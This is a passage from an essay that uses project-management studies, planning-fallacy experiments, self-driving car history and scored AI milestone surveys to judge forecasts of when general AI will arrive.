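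The errors described so far can occur even when everyone is honest, but some teams also hide problems they know about. Ford and Sterman describe such teams in *The Liar's Club*. Project leaders at a large defense contractor called their weekly meeting "the liar's club" because everyone there hid that their own part was behind schedule. Each hoped that somebody else would have to admit a delay first, which would give the others time to catch up without blame. At a carmaker, a manager said the engineers' culture forbade mentioning a problem until they had the solution.

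Ford and Sterman compare the engineers' silence to a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each person's best choice leaves the group worse off. This case is unusual because the engineers cooperate by staying silent, and their cooperation harms the project. Silence is easy to keep up because they expect to work together again.

Hiding every known error until final testing made the simulated Python project take 15 weeks longer than hiding none, and raised the total work from 134% to 200% of the nominal amount. The reported percentage fell for ten weeks as testers uncovered errors that others had concealed. Ford and Sterman estimated that the real Python team hid about half of the errors it found, but they used their judgment to choose a figure that fit the model and did not count the hidden errors.

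In the same simulation, the project finished 38 weeks late when teams concealed all their errors. Concealment caused 15 of those weeks, so the project would have been about 23 weeks late even if the teams had been honest. AI executives may inflate their estimates for investors and customers, but removing that motive would not be enough to make the estimates accurate.

### Armour's curve

Armour's *How We Build Things*, a column in Communications of the ACM, gives another reason why sincere people overstate progress. When a project manager asks programmers how complete a task is, they usually answer "about 90%", and often give the same answer a week later. If that becomes embarrassing, they may halve the remainder each time, answering 95%, then 97.5%, then 98.75%.

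Armour thinks the mistake is partly mathematical. People assume that a task which is 90% complete has used 90% of its time. But research on software projects suggests that the rate of work rises to a peak and then falls away in a long tail, following what statisticians call a Rayleigh curve. First the team prepares, then it produces most of the visible product, and then it spends a long time testing, correcting and dealing with exceptions. The share complete at time *t* is

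*C*(*t*) = 1 − exp(−*at*²),

where *a* sets the pace. The share still undone is exp(−*at*²), so the task is 90% complete when *at*² = ln 10, and 99.99% complete when *at*² = ln 10,000, which is 4 ln 10. The second value of *t*² is four times the first, so the second time is exactly twice the first. If 99.99% counts as finished, a team that correctly reports 90% is halfway through.

The curve never reaches 100%, so the share of the total time a team needs to reach 90% depends on how strictly "finished" is defined. If a project counts as finished with one part in 10^*k* of the work undone, the team passes 90% after 1/√*k* of the total time.

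| Standard for "finished" | Share of the total time used at 90% |
|---|---|
| 99% | 71% |
| 99.9% | 58% |
| 99.99% | 50% |
| 99.9999% | 41% |

A demonstration may need to work only 99% of the time, but a product that people rely on without checking must fail orders of magnitude less often. A system that works 90% of the time is therefore much further from being a finished product than from being ready to demonstrate.

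Armour's curve is an approximation, and it fits Rattlesnake much better than Python. If the finish is set at 99.99%, the curve predicts that a project will be 79% complete after 41% of its total time, and Rattlesnake reached that point after 42%. The curve predicts 73% completion after 38% of the total time, but Python took 57%. Armour also says that the rate of work peaks perhaps a third of the way through, which fits a finish at 99% better than one at 99.99%. The exact factor of two is therefore less reliable than the curve's general shape.

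If Armour's curve applied to AI, Brockman's 70–80% would leave about 14 to 18 years to go, counting from OpenAI's founding about ten years earlier and treating 99.99% as the finish. Constant speed from the same starting point would leave two and a half to a little over four years. There is no strong reason to prefer Armour's curve for AI, but the percentage alone doesn't rule it out.

Armour's other explanation may matter more for judging AI. He argues that writing software is mostly finding things out, since a team that already knew everything it needed could build the system as fast as it could type. Asking how complete a task is therefore amounts to asking "how much do you not yet know?"

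A programmer can list the known gaps, such as an undecided file format. Armour calls the unknown gaps second-order ignorance, or not knowing that one doesn't know something. Before Rattlesnake's prototype test, the engineers could list every step in the plan, but they couldn't list the redesigns because they hadn't found the faults. A person in this position guesses that the work is 90% complete, based on past experience, what the task has taught them so far, and some optimism and pride. Armour has noticed that experienced engineers are more realistic about what they don't know.

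### Defense contracts and learning

Percent complete can also be useful. The American military divides its large contracts into pieces of work, each with its own budget. When the contractor completes a piece, that piece's budget goes into a running total called earned value. Percent complete is earned value divided by the budget for the whole contract.

The same records give a simple forecast of the final cost. If a contractor has spent $60 million to finish work budgeted at $50 million, each dollar has bought 83 cents' worth of planned work. If that efficiency continues, a $100 million contract will cost $120 million.

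Christensen found in 1996 that once contracts were about 50% complete, such forecasts usually came within 10% of the final cost and stayed there. Kim, White and colleagues (2019) repeated the analysis on newer contracts in *Revisiting reliability of estimates at completion for department of defense contracts*. They found much the same, except that the forecasts reached this accuracy when contracts were 55% complete. They advise managers to treat the forecasts with caution until slightly past the midpoint.

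*Analyzing stability of estimates at completion for long duration development efforts* (Vuu, Ritschel and colleagues, 2025) examined 27 development efforts that lasted at least five years. Such efforts are more like AI research than contracts to produce known equipment are. Their cost forecasts became stable only at about 70% complete. The standard for stability is also easier to meet late in a contract, because most of the money has already been spent. When 30% of the cost is still to come, a forecast can be wrong about that part by a third and still be within 10% of the total. *Stability Properties in Department of Defense Contracts* (Petter, Ritschel and White, 2015) shows that earlier studies disagreed partly because researchers had changed what they meant by "stable".

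These forecasts come from a formula. When people working on the same kind of contracts made their own forecasts, they were less accurate. *Cost overrun optimism* (Christensen, 1994) compared the final costs of 64 completed contracts with estimates by the contractors and by the government staff who managed the contracts. Both groups were too optimistic throughout the contracts.

The Navy's A-12 attack aircraft was an extreme case. Christensen's *An Analysis of Cost Overruns on Defense Acquisition Contracts* reports that in April 1990 it was 37% complete and $459 million over budget. The contractors predicted a final overrun of $354 million, which meant recovering $105 million on the remaining work. By September each dollar spent was buying 72 cents' worth of planned work, down from 77 cents, and the Pentagon cancelled the aircraft the following January. Analysts who had reviewed more than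 500 contracts said that once a contract was 15% complete, its final overrun would be at least as large as its overrun to date.

The contractors had the same good records as the analysts, but they wrongly expected the rest of the project to go better than the part they had already seen. Psychologists call a similar tendency in people's estimates of their own tasks the planning fallacy.

Estimates based on judgment can improve, though. In *Subjective Estimates and Scheduling Decisions*, Abernathy compared the estimates people made during a real development project with how long the activities took. He found a strong learning effect, although earlier studies had suggested that people did not get better as they revised their estimates. This is one project, and its staff were estimating separate activities whose results they soon saw. People who estimate the distance to general capability get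 no such feedback.

### Self-driving cars

Self-driving cars are an example closer to AI, and for years people in the industry described them as nearly finished. In 1995 a minivan from Carnegie Mellon University steered itself for about 98% of a drive from Pittsburgh to San Diego, while people worked the pedals. In 2012 Sergey Brin, one of Google's founders, said that ordinary people would be able to use self-driving cars within five years. Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, called autonomous driving almost a solved problem in 2015. The next year he promised that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, but Tesla missed that date.

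Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, opened driverless rides to the public in part of the Phoenix area in 2020. Its service had reached 14 cities by September 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). That month it completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California alone, about 51,000 a day, according to state data (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

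How wrong Brin was depends on what he meant. If he meant driverless rides for some members of the public, they took eight years instead of five, which is a fairly small error for a new technology. If he meant rides for people almost anywhere, fourteen years have not been enough. The work is even less finished as a business. *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026) reports that the Alphabet division that includes Waymo lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter on revenue of $372 million.

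Tesla has moved more slowly towards cars that need no supervision. In August 2026 its robotaxis in Austin appeared to be running without human supervisors (Bonk, 2026, *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*). In October the company postponed unsupervised driving in customers' own cars to the second quarter of 2027, and then only inside its robotaxi zones (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones*). Musk called the problem almost solved more than a decade ago, but Tesla owners still can't let their cars drive anywhere unsupervised.

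One reason for the long tail is that serious driving errors are rare, so it takes a great many miles to find them. *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’* (Compton, 2026) reports the figure that the company gave investors in July. If incidents happen at random, a clean record over *n* miles gives 95% confidence that they occur no more than about once every *n*/3 miles, which for Tesla is once every 127,000 miles. American traffic kills about one person for every 80 million miles of driving, so a record of 380,000 miles can't show whether a car causes as few deaths as a human driver. Passengers can't feel the difference between a car that would cause a death every ten million miles and one that would cause a death every hundred million.

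After years of missed dates for self-driving cars, many observers and investors made the opposite mistake and decided that the technology would not work. General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi company, Cruise, in December 2024, when Waymo was already selling driverless rides in three large urban areas and growing fast. GM may have been right about its own chances, but Waymo's service showed that driverless cars could work.

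### Whether general AI resembles a project

An engineering project starts with a list, even if incomplete, of what it has to deliver, but nobody has such a list for general AI. Earned value divides the value of the work completed by the value of all the work planned, and nobody can supply that second figure for general capability. By Armour's reasoning, this should make an estimate of how close AI is to general capability less reliable than a programmer's estimate that a project is 90% complete, because more of the remaining work is second-order ignorance.

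But without a fixed list, the estimate can also be too low. Rattlesnake's engineers had to make every part of one chip work before anyone could sell it. AI researchers may find a method that supplies many missing abilities at once, as language models did for several of the subfields in Hanson's survey. The remaining distance would then be shorter than it looked. Project records contain few such cases, because a new method rarely completes half of a construction schedule at once.

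AI has something like undiscovered rework. Observers count an ability as achieved when models score well on a test of it, and harder or stranger tests then expose failures. Google's exam of easy questions exposed such failures in image understanding. But while chip designers trace a fault to one part and redo that part and whatever depends on it, AI developers often train a new model, which removes thousands of faults that no one had listed and may introduce new ones. Cooper's benchmark is therefore a reason to doubt a high percentage, but we can't use it to work out how much to subtract.

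The inputs to AI are growing much faster than those of an ordinary project. Armour's curve has a long tail partly because the rate of work falls after the peak, but in AI, spending, computing power and the number of researchers have all risen for years. The table shows how this growth could affect an estimate like Brockman's if the real share of the effort completed were lower than the reported 70%. It counts ten years from OpenAI's founding. The two lower figures are the real progress Cooper found at the end and the beginning of the lost year, when reported progress was about 70%.

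| Share of the total effort really done after ten years | Years left if effort stays constant | Years left if effort has doubled every year and continues to |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 4.3 | 0.5 |
| 60% | 6.7 | 0.7 |
| 30% | 23 | 1.7 |

If effort doubles every year, a project with 30% of the work done is less than two years from the end. On these assumptions, Brockman's expectation of AGI within a couple of years would be reasonable even in Cooper's worst case. If effort stayed constant, the same overestimate would make his forecast wrong by about twenty years.

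The last column assumes that more effort always produces more progress. The chip project that Ford and Sterman simulated ran late despite ample resources because redesigns, prototypes and tests had to be done in order. AI research also has steps that must happen in order. A large training run takes months, and researchers can't study a model's failures until they have trained it. If general capability depends on a long chain of such steps, doubling the budget will shorten the wait by much less than the table shows. Investors will also stop doubling their spending at some point, perhaps before the work is done.

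AI models now help to design their successors much more directly than chips do. AI writes most of the code at the leading laboratories, and if that speeds up research, the last stretch could go faster than any record of past projects would suggest. Cooper's accounting can help us estimate how much faster. Suppose researchers get 80% of their work right on each pass, so they do each piece of work 1.25 times on average. With AI they work three times as fast but get only 40% right, so they do each piece 2.5 times on average. Judging by the first pass, they would seem to be going three times as fast, but they would finish the project only 1.5 times as fast.

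Records of 22,000 developers suggest that some of this is happening, since review time and bugs grew along with individual output. But AI can also look for errors. In Cooper's simulations, finding errors sooner shortened projects at most levels of quality, with the smallest gains when quality was already very high or very low. If models become better than people at checking research, they could shorten the part of the work that engineers have most consistently underestimated.

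## Experiments on predicting when a task will be finished

Project records show that engineers often finish later than they expected, but it is hard to tell from a record whether they misjudged the work, hid problems or changed the plan. Psychologists have studied the same error in experiments that compare when people predict they will finish a task with when they do. Some experiments also compare the predictions of people doing a task with those of people who only watch. An AI expert judging the whole field is partly a worker and partly an onlooker, so it matters which predicts better.

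In *Intuitive Prediction*, a 1977 report published as a paper in 1979, Kahneman and Tversky used the term "planning fallacy" for people's tendency to underestimate how long their own tasks will take, even when they know that similar tasks ran late. They noted that scientists and writers are notorious for this, despite long experience of missing their own schedules. Wishful thinking explains some cases, but people also underestimate when they are penalised for it.

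Their explanation was that planners think through the steps of the job at hand instead of asking how long such jobs usually take. A building will be finished on time only if no delivery is late, nobody strikes and the weather holds. If a project faces ten independent possible delays, each with a 10% chance, the chance of avoiding all ten is 0.9 to the power of 10, or 35%, so a planner who dismisses each delay as unlikely will be late about two times in three. Kahneman and Tversky recommended the outside view, predicting from how similar cases turned out. Adding a safety margin to the plan rarely helps enough, because people keep the new estimate too close to their first one.

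### The thesis study

Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked 37 psychology students nearing the end of an honours thesis when they would hand it in. The students also gave one date assuming everything went as well as it possibly could, and another assuming everything went as badly as it could.

| | Average number of days | Students who finished by then |
|---|---|---|
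| Best case | 27.4 | 10.8% |
| Best guess | 33.9 | 29.7% |
| Worst case | 48.6 | 48.7% |
| Actual | 55.5 | |

The averages leave out four students who still had not finished two semesters later, so the real delay was even longer. Although students generally underestimated how long their theses would take, those who expected to take longer usually did, with a correlation of 0.77 between predicted and actual times.

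In a second study, students predicted that everyday academic work would take them 5.8 days, but it took 10.7. On average, they were 74% sure of meeting their predictions, but only 37% of them did. Buehler and colleagues told half of the students that their predictions would be checked for accuracy, and those students were just as optimistic as the others.

Buehler and colleagues recorded students thinking aloud as they predicted when they would finish an upcoming school project. In the 67 usable recordings, an average of 71% of a student's thoughts were plans for doing the work, and 3% were about what might go wrong. Only 7% were about past projects, mostly ones that had gone well.

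When the researchers asked for an example of a past delay, most students could describe one, but the reasons they gave were more temporary and more specific to the project than those they gave for a friend's delay. Someone who blames a broken computer for last term's late essay sees no reason to expect the next one to be late.

In a further experiment, students had one or two weeks to complete a computer assignment that took about an hour. Those who first recalled how close to deadlines they usually finished were still too optimistic about when they would finish. The optimism disappeared only among students who also had to describe how they might end up finishing this assignment at their usual time. On average, they predicted they would finish in 7.0 days and took 7.0, and 60% finished by the date they gave, compared with 29% of students who did neither exercise.

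Even so, the exercise did not make individual predictions more accurate. Students who did the exercise missed by 1.9 days on average, compared with 1.8 days for those who did not, because some who did it became too pessimistic. Relying entirely on the past would have been worse. The students remembered usually finishing 1.3 days before a deadline, which here would have meant taking about nine days on average, but they took less than seven.

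### Workers and onlookers

Buehler and colleagues then gave 123 other students information about the people doing the computer assignment and asked them to predict when those people would finish. These observers knew the deadline and the worker's own prediction. Some also saw the worker's plans, some the worker's account of past projects, and some both.

| | Average days |
|---|---|
| Workers' prediction | 5.5 |
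| Observers' prediction | 8.5 |
| Actual | 6.8 |

Observers overestimated how long the work would take by 1.7 days, while workers had underestimated it by 1.3 days. Nearly half of the observers mentioned the worker's past record, compared with 2% of the workers, and observers were about four times as likely to mention possible problems. Overall, observers were no more accurate than workers. The workers remembered finishing close to the deadline, which made them look slower than they were on this assignment, and observers who saw those memories predicted the latest finishing times.

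Other experiments have not found this difference. Roy, Christenfeld and Jones list five earlier studies in *Actors, observers, and the estimation of task duration* (2012). Two found workers more optimistic than observers, and three found no difference in bias. In their own experiment, they flipped a coin to decide which of two students would do a short task while the other watched. The table gives the median predictions in minutes.

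| | Worker | Observer | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting 250 sheets of paper | 5.0 | 4.0 | 7.0 |
| Finding spelling errors in a page | 5.5 | 6.0 | 4.0 |

Workers and observers were both too optimistic about the counting and too pessimistic about the spelling. The workers' predictions had a correlation of 0.38 with their actual times, compared with roughly zero for the observers' predictions, so the workers had some idea whether they would be faster or slower than other people.

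The results probably differ because the studies asked different questions. Roy and colleagues asked how many minutes of continuous work a task would take, while Buehler and colleagues asked on what date it would be done, which also depends on when a busy student finds time for it. An onlooker may expect interruptions that the worker ignores, but know no better than the worker how much work the task involves.

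An AI researcher who predicts when the next model will be ready resembles the students predicting their own work. Someone who predicts when the field will reach general capability is mostly an observer, because thousands of other people will do the work and nobody has a complete plan for it. Brockman is between the two, because he helps direct the work at one of the leading companies, but his forecast also depends on discoveries that nobody can schedule. An observer in AI has less evidence than the observers in the experiment, who could see how the same person had done on similar assignments.

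Experts can also be too optimistic about how long a task will take other people. *Time Predictions* (Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen, 2018) describes a study in which people predicted how long beginners would need to learn some voicemail operations. Highly experienced users were even more optimistic than the beginners. People with moderate experience were more realistic, perhaps because they remembered the difficulties better.

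### Biased memory

Kahneman and Tversky assumed that people have useful memories of how long past tasks took but neglect them. Roy, Christenfeld and McKenzie proposed in 2005 that people do use these memories, but that the memories are wrong. Hardly anyone times ordinary tasks, so people remember only an estimate, which is often too short and makes their predictions too short as well.

If this is right, optimism should be weakest for tasks that people have never done. Students who had never folded an origami rabbit predicted that three would take 20 minutes, but they took 11. Other students, who estimated the time afterwards, thought they had taken 10 minutes when they had taken 13.5. Similarly, in a study that Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen describe, pianists overestimated the length of recently learned pieces by 48% and underestimated pieces they knew extremely well by 19%. They may have remembered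 a familiar piece as a few large sections and a new one as many separate details. Familiarity made their estimates both more optimistic and more accurate.

The two explanations imply different remedies. If people ignore good memories, they should think harder about the past, but if the memories are wrong, they need records. In all three experiments in *Correcting Memory Improves Accuracy of Predicted Task Duration* (Roy, Mitten and Christenfeld, 2008), people made more accurate predictions when they were given measured times from the past, either their own or other people's. Accuracy did not improve in the thesis researchers' experiment with the computer assignment, where students had only their memories.

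Nobody has built general AI before, so the memory account gives no reason to expect people to underestimate how long it will take. The origami result is weak evidence that they might overestimate it. AI researchers do remember earlier advances, though, and may recall them as quicker or slower than they were. But those advances left dated papers and test results, so researchers can check their memories against them.

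### When people overestimate

Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen reviewed the research in 2012 and found no overall tendency towards optimism, which suggests that the best-known examples of the planning fallacy are misleading about prediction in general. The typical average error was 20–30%, and overestimates were about as common as underestimates. However, the median software project of at least 100 working hours took about 20% longer than predicted.

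People tend to overestimate how long short tasks take. Roy and Christenfeld (2008), in *Effect of task length on remembered and predicted duration*, found that people overestimated tasks of less than about two minutes and underestimated longer ones, both when remembering and when predicting. What counts as short depends on the range of durations people have in mind. In an experiment on time perception that Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen describe, people reproduced intervals of 494 to 847 milliseconds and made the longest ones too short. A week later the range was 847 to 1,200 milliseconds, and they made the 847-millisecond interval too long. In both sessions, their answers moved towards the middle of the range.

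If forecasts of general AI follow the same pattern, people will overestimate the time remaining when it is short and underestimate it when it is long. The direction of their error would then depend on the time they are trying to estimate. Results over milliseconds may not apply to forecasts over decades, but moving estimates towards the middle is a sensible response to uncertainty, so forecasters may well do it too.

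Some of the apparent optimism about large projects comes from how researchers choose cases. Suppose several equally able people each do a job that should take 100 hours. Some are unlucky and take 130, and others are lucky and take 80. Anyone who then sorts the jobs by how long they took will find that people underestimated the "large" ones, although all the jobs were the same. Stories about surprised inventors, such as Wilbur Wright, mislead in the same way because people choose those stories for the surprise.

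Estimates also depend on the length of time a question mentions. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen report that IT professionals who were asked how much of a project they could do in 20 hours said about 20%, while others who were asked about 100 hours said 50%. These answers imply that the whole project would take about 100 hours and 200 hours, respectively. Someone asked how far AI will get in the next year may likewise assume a faster pace than if asked about the next ten years.

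### Reference class forecasting

Kahneman and Tversky turned the outside view into a procedure. An expert first chooses a class of similar cases and finds out how they turned out. The expert then makes an intuitive estimate for the case at hand, judges how well such estimates usually predict outcomes, and moves the estimate towards the class average accordingly. If *ρ* is the correlation between intuitive estimates and outcomes, then

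corrected estimate = class average + *ρ* × (intuitive estimate − class average).

In their example, a publisher expects a book to sell 12,000 copies when similar books sell 4,000. The publisher could correctly pick the better seller of two books 80% of the time, which corresponds to a *ρ* of roughly 0.6. The corrected estimate is 4,000 + 0.6 × 8,000, or 8,800 copies.

Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, made a simpler version common in public planning. It takes the planners' own estimate and adds the overrun that similar projects have had. In 2002 he and two colleagues compared the estimated and final costs of 258 transport projects and found average overruns of 45% for rail, 34% for bridges and tunnels, and 20% for roads. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen cite his figures for the Olympics from 1960 to 2012, when the average overrun was 252% for the Summer Games and 135% for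 the Winter Games.

Under British guidance from 2004, based on Bent Flyvbjerg's transport data, planners add 40% to a railway's estimated cost to have an even chance of staying within budget, and 57% to have an 80% chance. If engineers expect a line to cost £100 million, a cautious government budgets £157 million without needing to know what will go wrong.

Railways are similar enough for this to work. Kahneman and Tversky warned that some questions, such as when somebody would find an effective cure for leukemia, are essentially unique, so there is little or no record of similar outcomes to use. For projects that are hard to compare directly, they suggested comparing percentage overruns, since the planners of a chip and an aircraft may be equally unrealistic even though the two products have little in common.

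To apply this method to general AI, one could treat it as a new technical product with a promised date, and use Brockman's forecast of a couple of years, made around the start of April 2026, as the plan. The products of the manager who spoke to Ford and Sterman took 225% of the projected time on average. If AGI overran by the same proportion, two years would become four and a half, and it would arrive in autumn 2030. One standard deviation on either side gives a range from early 2029 to mid-2032.

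General AI could equally belong with research goals that people pursue before anyone knows a method that will work, like the leukemia cure. AI researchers have been trying since 1956, or for 70 years. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate the chance of something that has not happened yet, gives the chance that *n* years of failure will be followed by at least *m* more as

(*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1).

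With *n* = 70, this chance falls to one half when *m* is 71, so AGI has even odds of arriving by 2097. The chance that it arrives within Brockman's two years is less than 3%.

Both classes are defensible, and their central dates are 67 years apart. Brockman's intuition does little to settle the matter. If *ρ* is 0.5, the correction changes his estimate from two years to a little over three using the product class, and to 36 using the research class. For the research class I use the median as the average, because Laplace's rule gives no finite mean. Even if *ρ* is 0.9, the research class gives about nine years. Nobody has the past AGI forecasts and outcomes needed to estimate *ρ*.

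The estimate from the research class also depends on what counts as an attempt. Laplace's rule gives every year since 1956 equal weight, although far more people and computing power are devoted to AI now than in 1986. If attempts are measured by effort instead, the chance of success reaches 50% once the total effort so far has doubled. If effort doubles every five years, that takes about five years and gives a date around 2031, close to the one from the product class. Most of the 67-year gap therefore comes from whether progress in AI research is assumed to depend on time or on effort.

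### Which AI forecasts fit the planning fallacy

The planning fallacy leads people to predict dates that are too early. Herbert Simon's 1960 forecast, which looked twenty years ahead, fits this pattern, and so do Musk's dates for self-driving cars. Both men were helping to build what they were predicting. Today, the most natural place to expect the fallacy is in AI companies' product dates, because the people who set them have a plan and can imagine it going well.

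Many forecasts about the field as a whole have instead expected slower progress than occurred. Cotra's 2026 forecasts for software engineering were too conservative, as were the dates implied by the language researchers in Hanson's survey, and experts have often underestimated progress on benchmarks. These forecasters had no plan for reaching the goal that could make them too hopeful. They may have resembled the observers of the computer assignment, who relied on a record of slower work and expected that pace to continue.

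Wanting to finish early can strengthen the planning fallacy. Roy and colleagues cite a study in which people who expected a tax refund predicted they would file their returns earlier than other people predicted, but they filed no earlier. According to *An Economic Model of the Planning Fallacy*, paying people for accurate predictions reduces the bias, and paying them to finish quickly makes it worse. An AI executive who is raising money gains more from predicting an early date than from predicting an accurate one. But hope can't explain every early forecast, since some people who expect general AI soonest, such as Kokotajlo, are also among those who fear it most.

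Group discussion can make time estimates more or less optimistic. The British Psychological Society describes an experiment by Buehler and two colleagues in which people became more optimistic when they made estimates together, because they focused on their own and their team-mates' skills. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen report a study in which software professionals became more realistic after discussion, apparently because together they thought of more work that the project would need. Staff at an AI company could therefore become more optimistic if they discuss how their next model will succeed, or less optimistic if they list what the model still can't do.

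Adding people to a group improves its estimate most when they estimate separately. The median of several predictions is always at least as close to the truth as half of them, but if everyone has heard the same number, the median will stay near it. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen describe a Norwegian public agency that announced a budget of €25 million when it invited bids for a software project. Most bids were close to that figure, but the project had cost about €80 million by the time the agency cancelled it. A widely repeated AGI date could have the same effect on experts who believe they are judging for themselves.

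Being outside a project seems to help most with judging uncertainty. In another study in the same book, software developers were far too confident in their time estimates for their own tasks, even when they could see their past errors. Other developers who saw the same records judged the uncertainty much more realistically. Managers could apply this result to AI companies' product schedules by having outsiders compare past launch dates with the promised dates. They couldn't do the same for general capability because it has no such record.

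## Dated predictions of AI milestones, scored

AI researchers have been predicting when general AI would arrive since the 1950s, and have also put dates on many smaller milestones. Many of those dates have now passed, so we can count how often researchers expected a milestone too early and how often too late. We can also check whether researchers give compatible answers when somebody rewords a question or asks it again a few years later.

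### The founders' predictions

In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem. Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, so chess took 39 years. In 1996 a computer proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem from the 1930s, so the theorem took 38 years if that result was important enough, and longer otherwise. Simon predicted in 1960 that machines would be able to do all human work by 1980, which has still not happened.

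Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, apparently expected general AI even sooner. In November 1970, Brad Darrach's *Life* magazine article *Meet Shakey, the First Electronic Person* quoted him as predicting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. The machine would be able to read Shakespeare, tell a joke and grease a car. Minsky later said Darrach had misquoted him. Today's models can explain Shakespeare better than most people, but a robot that can grease an unfamiliar car is probably some years away.

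Alan Turing predicted in 1950 that in about fifty years a computer would fool an average questioner at least 30% of the time in five minutes of typed conversation. Language models could do that by 2024, so his fifty-year estimate was about a third too short.

People remember these forecasts partly because they failed, and other researchers at the time were more cautious. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reproduces a 1972 poll in which Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists how many years it would take to build a computer as intelligent as an adult human. It lists 1% for ten years, 17% for twenty, 19% for fifty and 25% for more than fifty. These figures add up to only 62%, so they may be numbers of people rather than percentages, but either way about 70% of the answers were fifty years or more. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between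 Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* also describes public predictions from before 1980 as systematically more optimistic than later ones. Public predictions may underrepresent cautious researchers, who have little reason to announce that they expect nothing for fifty years.

By 2006 many researchers had become very pessimistic. At a conference marking the fiftieth anniversary of the 1956 workshop, 123 participants answered a question about how soon machines could simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Fifty said "more than 50 years" and another fifty said "never".

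### Armstrong and Sotala's collection

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, analysed a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, usually the midpoint of a range or the year to which the predictor gave a 50% chance. The dates varied enormously, and experts often differed by fifty years. But 34% of expert predictions and 39% of non-expert predictions were for a date 16 to 25 years ahead. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that the experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts.

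The predictions also did not fit a popular theory that people expect AI to arrive near the end of their own lives, just in time to save them from death. Only 12 of 55 fell within five years of the predictor's expected death. In AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a cleaned version of the same collection, the correlation between people's ages and how long they expected to wait for AI is almost exactly zero.

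The comparison of experts with non-experts was mistaken. Grace (2016) pointed out in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that the spreadsheet had no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had instead used a column that recorded how each person reached the prediction, in which "expert authority" was one of eight methods. An expert who gave an argument could therefore count as a non-expert, and five people, including Ray Kurzweil and Rodney Brooks, appeared in both groups. Sotala (2016) confirmed the error in a post with the same title, and noted that Grace could find it because he and Armstrong had published their data.

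Armstrong then counted the predictions again by group.

| Group | 10–25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

The groups are small, but their predictions seem to differ. People who work on AGI expect it soonest, perhaps because few people would choose that work if they thought success was a century away. The table doesn't show which group is right. In every group except the last, Armstrong still saw a tendency to predict AGI in 10 to 25 years, although the tendency was weak among ordinary AI researchers.

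Armstrong and Sotala found the same clustering among 15 predictions that had already failed, and suspected that newer predictions had the same faults. The similarity is weak evidence, because only predictions whose dates had passed by 2012 could be counted as failed, which excludes almost every long-range prediction.

If general AI arrives in 2030, someone who said in 2010 that it was twenty years away will look prescient, even if they had given the same answer since 1980. To separate skill from habit, we need to ask similar people the same question at different times.

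### Thirty-two milestones in 2016 and 2022

AI Impacts has collected dated predictions of AI milestones in its large surveys. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the 2016 survey, answered by 352 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences. The survey covered 32 milestones, such as folding laundry, winning at poker and writing a history essay, and at least 24 researchers gave dates for each. They estimated when each milestone would become feasible, meaning that one of the best-funded laboratories could achieve it within a year if it chose to.

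Alexander scored these predictions in *Through a Glass Darkly* in 2023. For each milestone, he took the median year by which respondents gave AI a 50% chance of having succeeded. By this measure, they expected six milestones too early and six too late. Only one milestone fell outside the range that respondents were 90% sure of, which was beating the best human players at the video game Angry Birds. AI still had not done this. The median date for writing a good high-school history essay was 2023, which was almost exactly right.

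That score depends on how one combines the answers. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues averaged respondents' probabilities instead of taking the median year, and got 2026 for the history essay. For a best-selling novel, Alexander's median is 2046, and Grace and colleagues got 2049. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, used a third method on the same survey and got 2059.

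The score also depends on who decides when AI has reached a milestone. Zhang and colleagues say that DeepMind's Agent57 met the milestone for Atari games in March 2020, but Alexander still counted it as unmet three years later. He also counts two others, transcribing accented speech and rebuilding a scene from a video, as reached when he scores the 2016 survey but as unmet when he scores the next one. Without those two, four milestones arrived ahead of the 2016 survey's dates instead of six.

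Zhang and colleagues counted two of their milestones as reached by the start of 2022. The 2016 answers implied that AI would reach about four by then, but the difference could easily be chance. Researchers in 2016 were therefore about right, or slightly too optimistic, about the next six years.

AI Impacts repeated the questions in the summer of 2022 with about 740 researchers, only 6% of whom had also answered in 2016. The new forecasts were much less accurate. AI had reached nine milestones by the time Alexander scored the answers, all earlier than the median respondent had expected. For eight of them, respondents had given less than a 10% chance of success that early.

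AI had reached three of the nine milestones before the survey began. Respondents expected AI to beat top poker players in 2027, but a program called Pluribus had done so in 2019. They expected AI to sort unfamiliar images into classes and to write a simple sorting program in 2025, but it could do both by 2021.

Respondents may have assumed that a survey would not ask about something that had already happened. But Alexander found another five milestones that were achieved by ChatGPT, which was released about three months after the survey closed. Respondents had expected those to take between four and ten years. Since the question was about feasibility, the correct answer was probably that these five were already feasible.

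Grace, Salvatier and colleagues had hoped that averaging many guesses would produce a better forecast than a typical individual's. Averaging removes errors that differ from person to person, but not an error that nearly everyone shares.

The respondents were also poor at predicting the order in which AI would reach the milestones. The correlation between how soon they expected AI to reach a milestone and how soon it did was only 0.1 to 0.2. In both surveys, Angry Birds was among the milestones they expected first.

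### Whether difficulty becomes a standard number of years

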